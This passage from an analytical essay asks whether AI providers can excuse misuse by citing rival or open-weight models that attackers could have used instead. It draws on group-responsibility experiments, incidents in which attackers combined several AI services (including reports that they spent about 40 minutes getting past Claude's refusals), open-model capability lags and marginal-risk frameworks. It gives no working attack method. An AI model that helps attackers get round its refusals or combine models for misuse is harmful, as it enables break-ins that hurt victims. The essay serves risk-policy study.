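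Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. People in groups were more likely to take it if they doubted that the other seven would all refuse. (The mice were healthy animals that laboratories had bred but did not need, and they would all have been killed without the experiment. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

Every mouse in the group condition died, compared with 46% when people decided alone. Most of this contrast, which Falk and colleagues call striking, follows from the rule that one person choosing to kill was enough to kill all the mice in a group. If people in groups had refused 54% of the time, as those deciding alone did, all eight would have refused in only 0.54⁸, or about 0.7%, of groups. The change in behavior was an increase of about 13 percentage points in the share of people who chose to kill. For AI providers,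 the arithmetic may be a bigger worry than the change in behavior, since even fairly conscientious companies will fail to stop an attack if one careless company is enough.

The increase was only just statistically significant, but it reappeared in a second experiment, in which people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation. When the groups repeated the choice after learning what had happened, the figure rose to about 71%, while repetition made almost no difference to people deciding alone.

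Falk and colleagues also ran a version in which group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. Once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money. Those later participants were in much the same position as a provider deciding whether to add a filter when an unfiltered rival is already on sale.

Some people did not use the excuse. In the mouse experiment, about 18% of those who were sure that refusing would save nothing still refused, and the figure in the charity experiment was almost the same.

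### When a norm gets in the way

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) asked whether the excuse that someone else would do it anyway works equally well for every kind of selfish act. In their experiments, a competitor might take a profitable but unethical opportunity if the participant turned it down. An earlier version (2017) reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead. The 2023 version claims only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect.

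The later wording is better because other results do not fit the simple version. Falk and colleagues found their effect when the act was killing a healthy animal, which many people would regard as plainly wrong. An experiment by Giorgia Romagnoli and colleagues, summarised by the University of Bologna, compared markets where people trade one unit with markets where they trade several. Morals eroded completely in the multi-unit markets, mainly because participants thought others would trade anyway. Changes in social norms did not explain the result. Participants also came to underestimate how moral other people were.

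Using the excuse may also weaken the norm against it. Danzer and Holzmann gave consumers statements excusing selfish behaviour, including the claim that someone else would do the same. *Excuse My Behavior*, the experiment's public registration, planned for four groups of 600 participants. The excuses changed participants' beliefs about how common selfish behaviour is and how acceptable others find it, and made behaving selfishly feel less wrong. If something similar happens in the AI industry, each provider that publicly points to its rivals may make it easier for the next one to use the same excuse.

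### Does common practice make it a good excuse?

A provider could fairly argue that widespread moral judgements deserve some weight, since philosophers also rely on them when they use examples about assassins and drowning children. But the lower ratings here were for helping to build ships, and a sizeable minority of participants did not lower their ratings at all.

The experiments on conduct give the provider some factual support. In the charity experiment, participants who thought that refusing would probably achieve nothing were right, because the chance of being decisive was only about 0.2% given how often people refused. Participants greatly overestimated this chance. They do not seem to have been fooling themselves to justify taking the money, since 87 observers with nothing at stake made similar estimates.

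Yet the groups did badly by their own standards. Falk and colleagues estimated from people's choices and beliefs in the mouse experiment that the average participant found the death of eight mice as bad as losing about €71. Even after counting the money people took, the average participant ended up about €65 worse off than if everyone had refused. The exact figures depend on strong assumptions about how moral feelings vary between people, but they show how an argument that is correct for each person can produce a result that most of the group would reject, as with the two missing filters.

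People who say they were replaceable do not always think this excuses them. Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, went to prison for helping to hide the energy company's losses. He later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared this reasoning to excusing a murder because someone else would have committed it.

### From eight students to four companies

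The participants in the mouse and charity experiments were mostly students making one or two choices for €10. In the mouse experiment they collected their money in sealed envelopes, so nobody would know what each person had earned. A company makes many such choices, and customers, journalists or a court may later examine them. That scrutiny could make a company more careful than an anonymous student. But an engineer who leaves out a filter may never feel personally responsible, because the decision passed through several departments.

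The participants also knew the exact rules but could not negotiate with one another, whereas providers know less about their rivals but can negotiate with them. A company that lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker may also be trying to protect its sales rather than reasoning that the harm will happen anyway.

The ship ratings are a poor guide to what a jury would do. Wu and Gerstenberg's participants could see every possible replacement on the screen, and each replacement who agreed would certainly have done the job. Jurors would hear about P2 from P1's lawyers, and the victims' lawyers would dispute whether P2 would have done as well. Jurors would also hear about an attacker who intended the harm, and perhaps about warnings that the provider ignored, neither of which had an equivalent in the ship experiments.

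People may also blame a provider more if it influences its rivals. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) found in three experiments that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others, especially if they know about their potential impact. The experiments were not about AI, but if the finding carries over, a market leader whose safeguards other companies copy could get more blame than a small provider with an equally replaceable model.

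## Can attackers really switch to another model?

The substitution argument includes the prediction that if P1 had refused, the attacker would have gone to P2 and got an equally good plan. In the twelve-model example, this was either assumed or given a made-up probability. The real evidence is patchy. Investigators have described a few attacks that involved several models, testers have compared what different models can do, and criminologists have studied what people did after losing some other means of causing harm.

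### What has to be true for a rival to make no difference

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for a company to weaken its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's without increasing the risk of misuse. They rate how plausible each condition is, and they do not claim the list is complete.

| Condition | What it requires | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Attackers know about the competitor's riskier model | Questionable |
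| Low switching costs | Attackers can move to that model with little trouble | Questionable |
| No complementarities | Using both models gives attackers no extra benefit | Unlikely |

The ratings are policy researchers' judgements, not measurements. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, except for models that need a lot of computing power or are hard to connect to other software. They have more doubts about the other "questionable" condition, awareness. Facts about a model's dangerous abilities may never become public, so a criminal may not realise that a model already on sale could do what he wants.

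The substitution argument concerns the opposite case, in which the provider had been stricter. The attacker is then a little more likely to know about P2, because a refusal from P1 gives him a reason to look for it that he wouldn't have if P1 had given him his plan. Switching may still take some effort. Someone who types questions into a chat window can just open another, but someone who has spent a month building tools around one model has to adapt and test them again.

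The condition about extra benefits is the hardest to meet, because two equally capable models can be good at different things. Suppose P1 and P2 can each produce a workable plan against half of all victims, and their failures are independent. An attacker with only one model succeeds against 50% of victims. With both, he succeeds against 75%, since both fail against only 25%. If P1's provider withholds it, his success rate drops from 75% to 50%, which prevents a third of his successful attacks even though he still has an equally capable model. Withholding P1 would prevent no attacks only if P2 could produce a workable plan against every victim that P1 could.

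*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own. Williams and colleagues cite this paper to support their "unlikely" rating.

### Two AI services and 600 firewalls

In the FortiGate break-ins of January and February 2026, the attacker moved between AI providers. AWS did not name the providers, but it found that a person or small group had used their services in "complementary roles". The attacker used one service to write tools, plan attacks and help with general tasks, and went to the second for more planning help when stuck inside a particular victim's network.

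This supports a provider's substitution argument on whether attackers know of other models and how easily they can switch. AWS rated the attacker's technical skill as low to medium, yet they knew of two services, had access to both and used the second in the middle of an operation. Both services also produced attack plans, so if either had refused, the other would have been an obvious place to ask.

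But the attacker turned to the second service because the first was not enough. If the second one's advice helped at all, the pair enabled more harm than the first service alone, so the condition about extra benefits is not met. The benefit may have been small. AWS gives no figure for how often the advice worked and reports that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward routes.

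AWS also found that when the attacker met well-defended systems, they moved on to easier targets. This is some evidence against the prediction that a refusal would have sent them straight to an equally good model. The attacker did sometimes look for more help, but they often avoided obstacles instead.

The harm in this case also came from many separate break-ins, unlike the single attack in the twelve-model example. Delay alone could therefore have reduced it, as with the late plan considered earlier. The attacker got into more than 600 devices in about five and a half weeks, or roughly 110 a week. If the main service had refused and the attacker had needed a week to resume with another, about 110 break-ins might not have happened, unless the attacker had carried on for a week longer.

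### Claude and ChatGPT in the Mexican breach

In February 2026, the Israeli security start-up Gambit Security reported that a hacker had stolen data from Mexican government agencies with help from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit said the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or needed more information. But OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its usage rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. Anthropic did not dispute the misuse of Claude. It also banned the accounts, and said Claude had refused some requests even after the campaign began.

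Gambit's full report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, followed in April and described a more distinct role for OpenAI's model. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* (2026) summarises the report. A small group used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude generated and carried out about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The attackers used GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data from 305 internal servers, which produced 2,597 reports, and then gave those reports to Claude.

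In the February version, ChatGPT filled gaps that Claude had left, so the two models overlapped. In the April version, they did different work, and one model's output made the other more useful, which suggests they were complements. If so, neither provider can call the other's model a substitute for its own without showing that the other model could have done the same work.

OpenAI and Gambit could both be right. OpenAI was talking about attempts it had recognised as breaking its rules. A request to summarise a document may not look like a violation, so its models might have refused the openly criminal requests and answered the routine-looking ones. One account may also be wrong, and both companies had something to gain. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that its safeguards had worked. Some of the supposed victims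 also disagreed with Gambit. According to Claims Journal, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems.

Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, repeats the claim that the attackers used several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1. But it relies on Gambit's report and on a report by another security firm, CloudSEK, about activity in June 2026, so it does not settle the disagreement. If the same people were behind the June activity, the account bans did not keep them away from AI models for long.

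The disagreement affects whether either company can argue that another model could have replaced its own. If OpenAI's tools refused everything, the attackers tried perhaps the best-known alternative to Claude and got no help from it. Anthropic would then have trouble claiming that ChatGPT could have replaced Claude, and OpenAI's model would have contributed nothing to the attack. If Gambit is right, the attackers could get help from both companies' models. To argue that its own model was replaceable, OpenAI would then have to name another that could have done the same work, and Claude would be a possible candidate.

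The attackers also kept using Claude despite its refusals. Live Science reports that they needed about 40 minutes to overcome its safeguards, and that Claude continued to refuse or question some requests throughout the campaign. If an equally good model without these obstacles had been available, they would presumably have used it instead. They may have thought Claude was better, or found it easier to persist than to switch. But 40 minutes is a small part of a campaign of two and a half months, so their persistence is weak evidence of what they would have done after a week of refusals.

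The earlier calculations needed the probability that a substitute would work, which we can't estimate from either case. AWS and Gambit both found records that attackers had left exposed. More careful attackers may use more models, or run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider can watch. A person who gives up after one model refuses leaves no break-in to investigate, so a collection of successful attacks overrepresents people who found a way around a refusal. Providers could get a better estimate by comparing records to see how many of the people they refused or banned then became a rival's customers, though this would miss anyone who moved to a privately run model.

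### A substitute that arrives in the spring

A provider that says the attacker could have used a rival's closed model has to show that the rival's model would have answered the attacker's requests. Pointing to an open-weight model avoids much of that difficulty, but the model must have existed and been good enough for the task on the day of the attack.

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch combines scores from many tests into one index of general ability. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better.

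This standard is generous to open-weight models, because an open model counted as having plausibly caught up if it beat the earlier leader in as few as 5% of the simulations Epoch used to represent uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher than the leader's, the gap grew to six months.

Epoch gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, but this matters less here because outside attackers normally can't use those models either. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public and private tests, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests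 may overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside services that may make them perform worse.

General ability is only a rough guide to whether a model can help with a particular crime. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on cyberattacks specifically. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

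AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also have no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected organisation. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The latest figure gives no sign that the gap is still closing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Epoch and AISI use different measures, so this does not prove that the gap has widened. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, significantly below the most recent frontier models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar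 conclusion about GLM-5.2, though it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber when it came out.

The Mexican breach shows how much the dates can matter. On Gambit's later account, the campaign ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Epoch AI gives these scores for some of the models available by the end of that period:

| Model | Type | Released | Epoch's index |
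|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Closed | April 2025 | 137.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Open-weight | August 2025 | 140.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | November 2025 | 149.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | Open-weight | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Closed | December 2025 | 153.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Open-weight | January 2026 | 148.2 |

GPT-4.1 was already old when the campaign began, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored clearly higher. OpenAI would therefore have a good case, based on general ability, that the attackers could have used another model for whatever GPT-4.1 did for them. But one of the candidates, gpt-oss-120b, would be awkward for OpenAI to name because it is OpenAI's own open-weight model.

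Anthropic's position would depend on which Claude model the attackers used. Suppose it was Opus 4.5, the strongest on sale for most of the campaign. It scored above the open-weight models in the table, although the margins of error overlap. The gap was clearer on cyber tasks. According to AISI, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months after Opus 4.5, was comparable to it on the short tasks, and GLM-5.2 matched it on the simulated networks only in June. The attackers therefore could not have turned to an open-weight model in December 2025 for help that such models could not give until the spring or summer of 2026.

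Other closed models were equally capable. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 from mid-December. But if OpenAI's statement about refusals is right, lack of ability was not the obstacle.

The lag therefore matters most for demanding pieces. If P1 wrote something that a year-old model could also have written, an open-weight substitute probably existed. If P1 was the only model that could write it, its provider cannot excuse an attack in the first month by pointing to a model released in the sixth. Suppose P1 stays on sale for two years, attackers misuse it at a steady rate, and an open-weight model catches up after six months. A quarter of the attacks happen before that substitute exists.

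Once a capable open-weight model arrives, price is unlikely to deter many attackers. AISI estimated that one long test run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open-weight models. The months before open-weight models catch up are therefore valuable mainly because they give defenders time to prepare.

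### When people lost another means of harm

The most direct test of the substitution argument would be to take a model off the market and count the attacks that followed. Researchers have done something similar for other means of harm, and the results are less favourable to the provider than one might expect.

In the early 1960s, the gas in British homes contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and it accounted for more than 40% of suicides. Suppliers then gradually removed the carbon monoxide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, compared the numbers for England and Wales before and after:

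| Suicides in England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| By domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 |
| By all other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 |

The total number of suicides fell by 35%, even though other methods were available throughout and suicide was increasing in most other European countries. A simple version of the substitution argument would have predicted little change. Suicides by gas fell by 2,345, while those by other methods rose by 324. Even if the whole rise consisted of people who would otherwise have used gas, it would equal only about 14% of the fall. The share who switched could be higher, because deaths by other methods might have declined if the gas had stayed the same. But Clarke and Mayhew concluded that few of the people who could no longer use gas found another way.

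A suicidal crisis can pass, but a criminal who expects to make money may still want it next month. Domestic gas was also already in people's homes, and the alternatives could be harder to use or more frightening. For many attackers, a second chatbot is no harder to use or more frightening than the first. The biggest difference is that changing the gas supply removed one method for almost everybody, which is more like all four planning providers withholding their models than P1's provider acting alone.

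Research on crime prevention provides evidence about people who are trying to gain something. Criminologists call it "displacement" when crime moves to another place, time, target or method after someone blocks the original opportunity. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, with 574 observations of whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell somewhere that the measure did not cover. Thirteen of the evaluations allowed a comparison of overall gains and losses across places. In those, when crime did move to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction that the measure achieved.

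The 26% is a share of observations, not of crimes, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of offenders switched. Evaluators can also miss displacement if a burglar starts burgling homes in a distant town or takes up fraud. And switching AI models may be easier than learning a new kind of crime. The review is good evidence against assuming that blocked offenders *always* switch, but we can't derive a probability for P2 from it.

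The market for paid denial-of-service attacks is a closer comparison. For a few tens of dollars a month, these services let customers with little skill knock websites or other people's internet connections offline, and many sellers offer similar services. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack data to measure how attacks changed after police and others acted against these services. Closing individual services led to significant but short-lived drops in attacks, while broader action had longer-lasting effects. When a large hacking forum closed the market where sellers advertised, attacks stayed lower for 13 weeks. In December 2018, an FBI operation that combined several closures with arrests cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

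This result supports the provider's claim that one company's refusal may have little lasting effect, since customers seem to have found other sellers, or new sellers appeared. But even a temporary reduction prevents harm. Cutting attacks by a third for ten weeks prevents as many as stopping them all for more than three weeks. The longer-lasting effects of broad action also fit the twelve-model example, where withholding one model was not enough.

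The study counted attacks and did not follow individual customers, so it cannot show who switched and who gave up. Arrests may also have frightened people who would only have been inconvenienced by a website closing, and a chatbot's refusal carries no such threat. The comparison may exaggerate how quickly substitutes for the most capable AI models appear, because a seller of denial-of-service attacks can easily reopen under a new name, while few companies can train a leading model and open-weight models take months to catch up. For less demanding tasks, capable open-weight models are already available, so an attacker could switch faster than those customers did.

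## How does marginal-risk assessment of open models handle several replaceable pieces?

After an attack, investigators can ask whether another model would have served as well. A company has to answer that question before it publishes an open-weight model, and it cannot take the model back if the answer is wrong. The usual method, estimating the model's marginal risk, works fairly well when an attack needs one piece with one obvious alternative source, but much less well when the attack needs several pieces and several models can supply each one.

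### Six steps and a search engine

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed the marginal-risk method that later writing on risk thresholds and company policies draws on. They criticized research that judges an open model's risk without comparing it to a baseline such as the internet. For example, a researcher might call a model dangerous because it gives accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, even though anyone can find the same information with a search engine. They cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They added that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

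They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. An assessor estimates it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, with what resources and in what way.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
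4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the answers so far.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, since defences improve too.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then used these steps to check seven published studies of misuse, covering dangers from phishing to biological weapons. Six of the studies had incomplete analyses. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

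Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two examples and found a low marginal risk in only one. That was finding flaws in software, where they judged the risk low as of February 2024. Attackers had automated tools for this long before language models, defenders can use the same tools on systems they know better, and no attacker was known to have succeeded at it with an open model. The other example was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with photo-editing software, and a single bot had produced more than 100,000. But someone could adapt an open model to produce images of one particular person, and non-experts could then use it, sometimes on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. Photo-editing software could produce the same kind of picture, but it took more skill and time, so its existence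 did not bring the added risk close to zero.

The US government soon used the same kind of comparison. An executive order of October 2023 had required the Department of Commerce to report to the President on open models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The NTIA assessed the risks and benefits that open weights add to those of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it recommended leaving open models unrestricted while the government collected evidence and prepared to act if the risks grew. That plan is reasonable for models that companies have not yet published, but once the evidence arrives, the government can do little about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

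### All open models, or just this one?

In their second and third steps, Kapoor and colleagues remove open models as a group rather than one at a time, which matters a great deal when models can substitute for each other. Suppose that the four planning models in the twelve-model example are all open-weight, and that no closed model or older tool can write the plan. Without open models there would be no plan and no attack, so open models as a group add all of the risk. But if the provider of P1 follows the same six steps for its own release, and counts P2, P3 and P4 as part of the existing risk, it finds that P1 adds none. The other three providers can find the same about their own models.

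Both calculations are correct, like the narrow and broad versions of the but-for test. But a legislator would be wrong to add up the companies' answers and conclude that open models are harmless.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an assessor can use the present situation as the baseline or choose another, even a hypothetical one. They also admitted that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it gives no way of weighing risks against benefits and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

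Another limit they mention is coordination. To reduce sexual images made without consent, developers of open models would have to work with the websites that host adapted versions and the social media platforms where the images spread. So they do recognise that some harms depend on several companies. The framework's first step, describing how the misuse would happen, is also a natural place to list the pieces an attacker needs. But none of the six steps requires the assessor to test a model together with other models.

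### A baseline from 2023 or from last week

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separated two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the companies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

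The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose an attacker would succeed 2% of the time with 2023 technology, 9% of the time with the best model already available, and 10% of the time with a new model. The new model adds eight percentage points over the pre-AI baseline but only one over the post-AI baseline. A company could truthfully publish either number, and a reader who did not know the baseline could not tell whether the model was a major danger or a minor one.

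There is a good case for the post-AI figure, because it estimates what would change if the company withheld the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives further objections to a fixed baseline. A company that sticks to a standard from 2023 may fall behind rivals that don't, and may be unable to keep it up unless the whole industry adopts it. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The first objection is about the effect on the company rather than the size of the risk, but the last is a real measurement problem. If criminals have become better organised since 2023, a comparison with 2023 will wrongly include some of the resulting increase in risk in AI's share.

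Researchers who build numerical models of risk have tended to choose a fixed baseline. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the baseline assumes no significant use of AI, and the marginal risk is the risk added when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. The scenarios include the theft of company data and ransomware attacks on small businesses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the baseline numbers from the past frequency of such events, accounts of real incidents, and the judgement of experts who review each scenario.

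A provider cannot eliminate a figure of this kind by pointing to rivals' models, because those models are on the same side of the comparison as its own. But the figure covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much P1 added. It may also get harder to estimate each year, because experts have to imagine how today's criminals would manage without tools they now use routinely.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a middle position. It says that where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, companies should usually set limits on the added risk rather than on the total. But it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own or only its competitors'. If a company may count its own, it can release a second version of a model and argue that the first is an adequate substitute. The paper also warns against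 counting models that competitors are expected to release, since each company might then behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. This is the same problem as the two missing filters, except that the rival's carelessness has not happened yet.

Other industries also compare new products with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation, "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the current state of the art. This principle supports a post-AI baseline less than it appears to, because a new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, so if it is equally safe, the total risk stays the same. A new AI model is normally added to the models already available, and attackers can use all of them.

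### Ten small steps

Suppose ten companies each release a model, one after another, and each release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point. Every company has promised not to add more than two points. With a post-AI baseline, each company measures the risk its model adds to a world that already contains the earlier ones, and finds an increase of one point. All ten models are released, and the yearly chance of an attack rises by ten points in total.

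If the companies had fixed the baseline before the first release and measured the total increase since then, the third release would have broken the limit. The third company could reasonably call this unfair, since its model is no more dangerous than the first two. But that complaint is about who should bear the burden of staying within the limit, and it doesn't reduce the three-point increase.

Hardly anyone disputes that small increases in risk over successive releases can build up into large ones, even if each release looks acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this effect "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that with shifting baselines, absolute risk may rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the same point about successive releases in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, citing the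 *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so the concern is not confined to people who oppose such releases.

*Marginal risk is BS* also describes ten companies that each add 1% risk, but they do so every month. The post says a company can also get a large increase past the limit by splitting it across releases. Instead of releasing one model that adds five points, the company could release five versions that add one point each, and every version would pass.

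*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Whether it does depends on how companies write the limit. If each release may add one point of risk, risk grows steadily, by ten points over ten releases. If each may add 10% of the current risk, the permitted increases keep getting bigger, and ten releases multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Even with absolute limits, risk could accelerate if the number of releases per year kept rising, as the first paper also mentions.

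That paper says it could be valuable to compare a new language model with others when assessing the marginal risk of releasing it. But it objects to making an open-weight release depend on how much riskier the model is than the last one, and calls this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

### When the later steps really are smaller

Critics of marginal risk sometimes assume that every release adds about as much as the one before. *Marginal risk is BS* at first argued that with three to ten leading developers, the risk from each should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply to the post gave a counterexample about AI that escapes human control, not about misuse. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI to appear has a 90% chance of doing so. The cumulative risk works out as follows:

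| Developers | Chance of disaster | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds much less than a third of the total. The post's writer accepted the correction and noted in a footnote that such risks are partly overdetermined and tend to occur together because developers use similar technology. The writer added that more developers may also mean fiercer competition and more risk-taking, which would raise the figures again.

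The third developer could cite the table to argue that its project makes little difference. On these numbers that is true, and it would be a mistake to assign it a third of the 89% risk just because there are three developers. But when the total chance of disaster is 89%, the fact that the latest addition was under three points doesn't show that the safety rules are working.

A small post-AI score can therefore mean two different things. In the ten-release example, each company that withheld its release would have lowered the risk by a full point. In the reply's example, the third developer could do very little alone to lower the risk, and only all three together could remove it. A company that reports "one point" without saying which situation it is in leaves out what a regulator most needs to know.

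Another reply argued that people who work at AI companies don't excuse themselves by saying the extra harm is small, because they believe their own contribution improves the chances of a good outcome. The post's writer answered that the post was criticizing marginal risk as an official standard, not anyone's private reasons. Both points seem fair, since a company could sincerely believe it does more good than harm and still use a standard that lets total risk rise.

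### Two harmless models

So far each release has added some risk that a careful test could detect, but complements create a different problem. Suppose an attack needs both a plan and code. Model A can write only the plan, and model B only the code. Either model alone creates no risk of an attack, but together they create a 10% risk. Developers later release A2, which plans as well as A, and B2, which codes as well as B.

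| Release, in order | Score if testers use it alone | Score if testers add it to all earlier models | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0 | 10 points | 10% |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

If testers examine each model alone, all four score zero, and testers attribute none of the 10% risk to any release. This happens even with a pre-AI baseline. A fixed baseline settles what testers subtract, but they must also decide what else the attacker can use alongside the new model. If they assume the attacker has only the new model, they miss the risk from the combination whether they compare with 2023 or with last week.

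The third column shows the result of a post-AI baseline when testers let the attacker use everything already available. The whole 10% is then assigned to B because B came second. If B had come first, it would have been assigned to A, even though neither provider did anything different. (The Shapley value, which averages over the possible orders, would give A and B five points each if they were the only two models.) Once each model has an equivalent, every later release scores zero.

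In the twelve-model example, only the release that first gives attackers all three pieces scores above zero, whatever the order of release. The other eleven providers can each honestly report that their model added no marginal risk when it came out.

The scores in the third column add up to the total, as they always will if testers do the work properly, because each score is the total after a release minus the total before it. A running sum would therefore include all the risk, but in practice each company only compares its own score with its own limit, so nobody has to look at the sum.

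This kind of test could prevent the attack if every provider obeyed it. With a two-point limit, B's provider would have to hold B back. B2's provider would then assess B2 against a baseline without B, get a score of ten points, and hold it back too. But if a single provider of a coding model ignores the limit, the baseline changes and every later coding model passes. The Frontier Model Forum makes the general point that an irresponsible company can release a risky model and shift the baseline for everyone else.

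The order also gives providers an incentive to time their releases for a better score, which does not make their models any safer. A provider whose model complements others scores better by releasing before the other piece exists, while a provider whose model duplicates an existing one scores better by waiting.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt's finding about combinations of safe models, along with some of the research that Tse and colleagues review, suggests that cases like A and B could arise in practice. Developers can remove hazardous material from a model's training data. This seems to be one of the most durable protections for an open-weight model, because later users cannot easily draw out knowledge that the model never acquired. However, the model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it during use or connects the model to a source that contains it. A filtered model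 might, to its developer's credit, do very badly when tested alone, but do much better for an attacker who uses a second, less carefully filtered model to supply the missing information.

Tse and colleagues come closer than Kapoor and colleagues to testing combinations. They want developers to assess the whole range of modified versions that users might make from an open model, including versions merged with other models. They also want developers to test again after any significant change to the training data, the model's design, its tools or the way it is released. But those are all changes the developer makes. A became dangerous when B came out, but A itself had not changed, so its provider would have no reason to test it again.

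### What would catch the combination

To deal with A and B, an assessor would need to test sets of models, because no test of either one alone can detect the risk. Twelve models can form 66 pairs and 220 sets of three, and a new release adds more, but an assessor who knows which pieces an attack requires can skip most of these combinations. A new planning model needs testing in only one combination, with the best available coding model and the best available model for writing messages. The number of tests then depends mostly on how many kinds of attack the assessor worries about. This approach can still miss risks, because an attacker may divide up the work in a way the assessor didn't think of, and the model that is best at a piece on its own may not be the one that combines best with the others.

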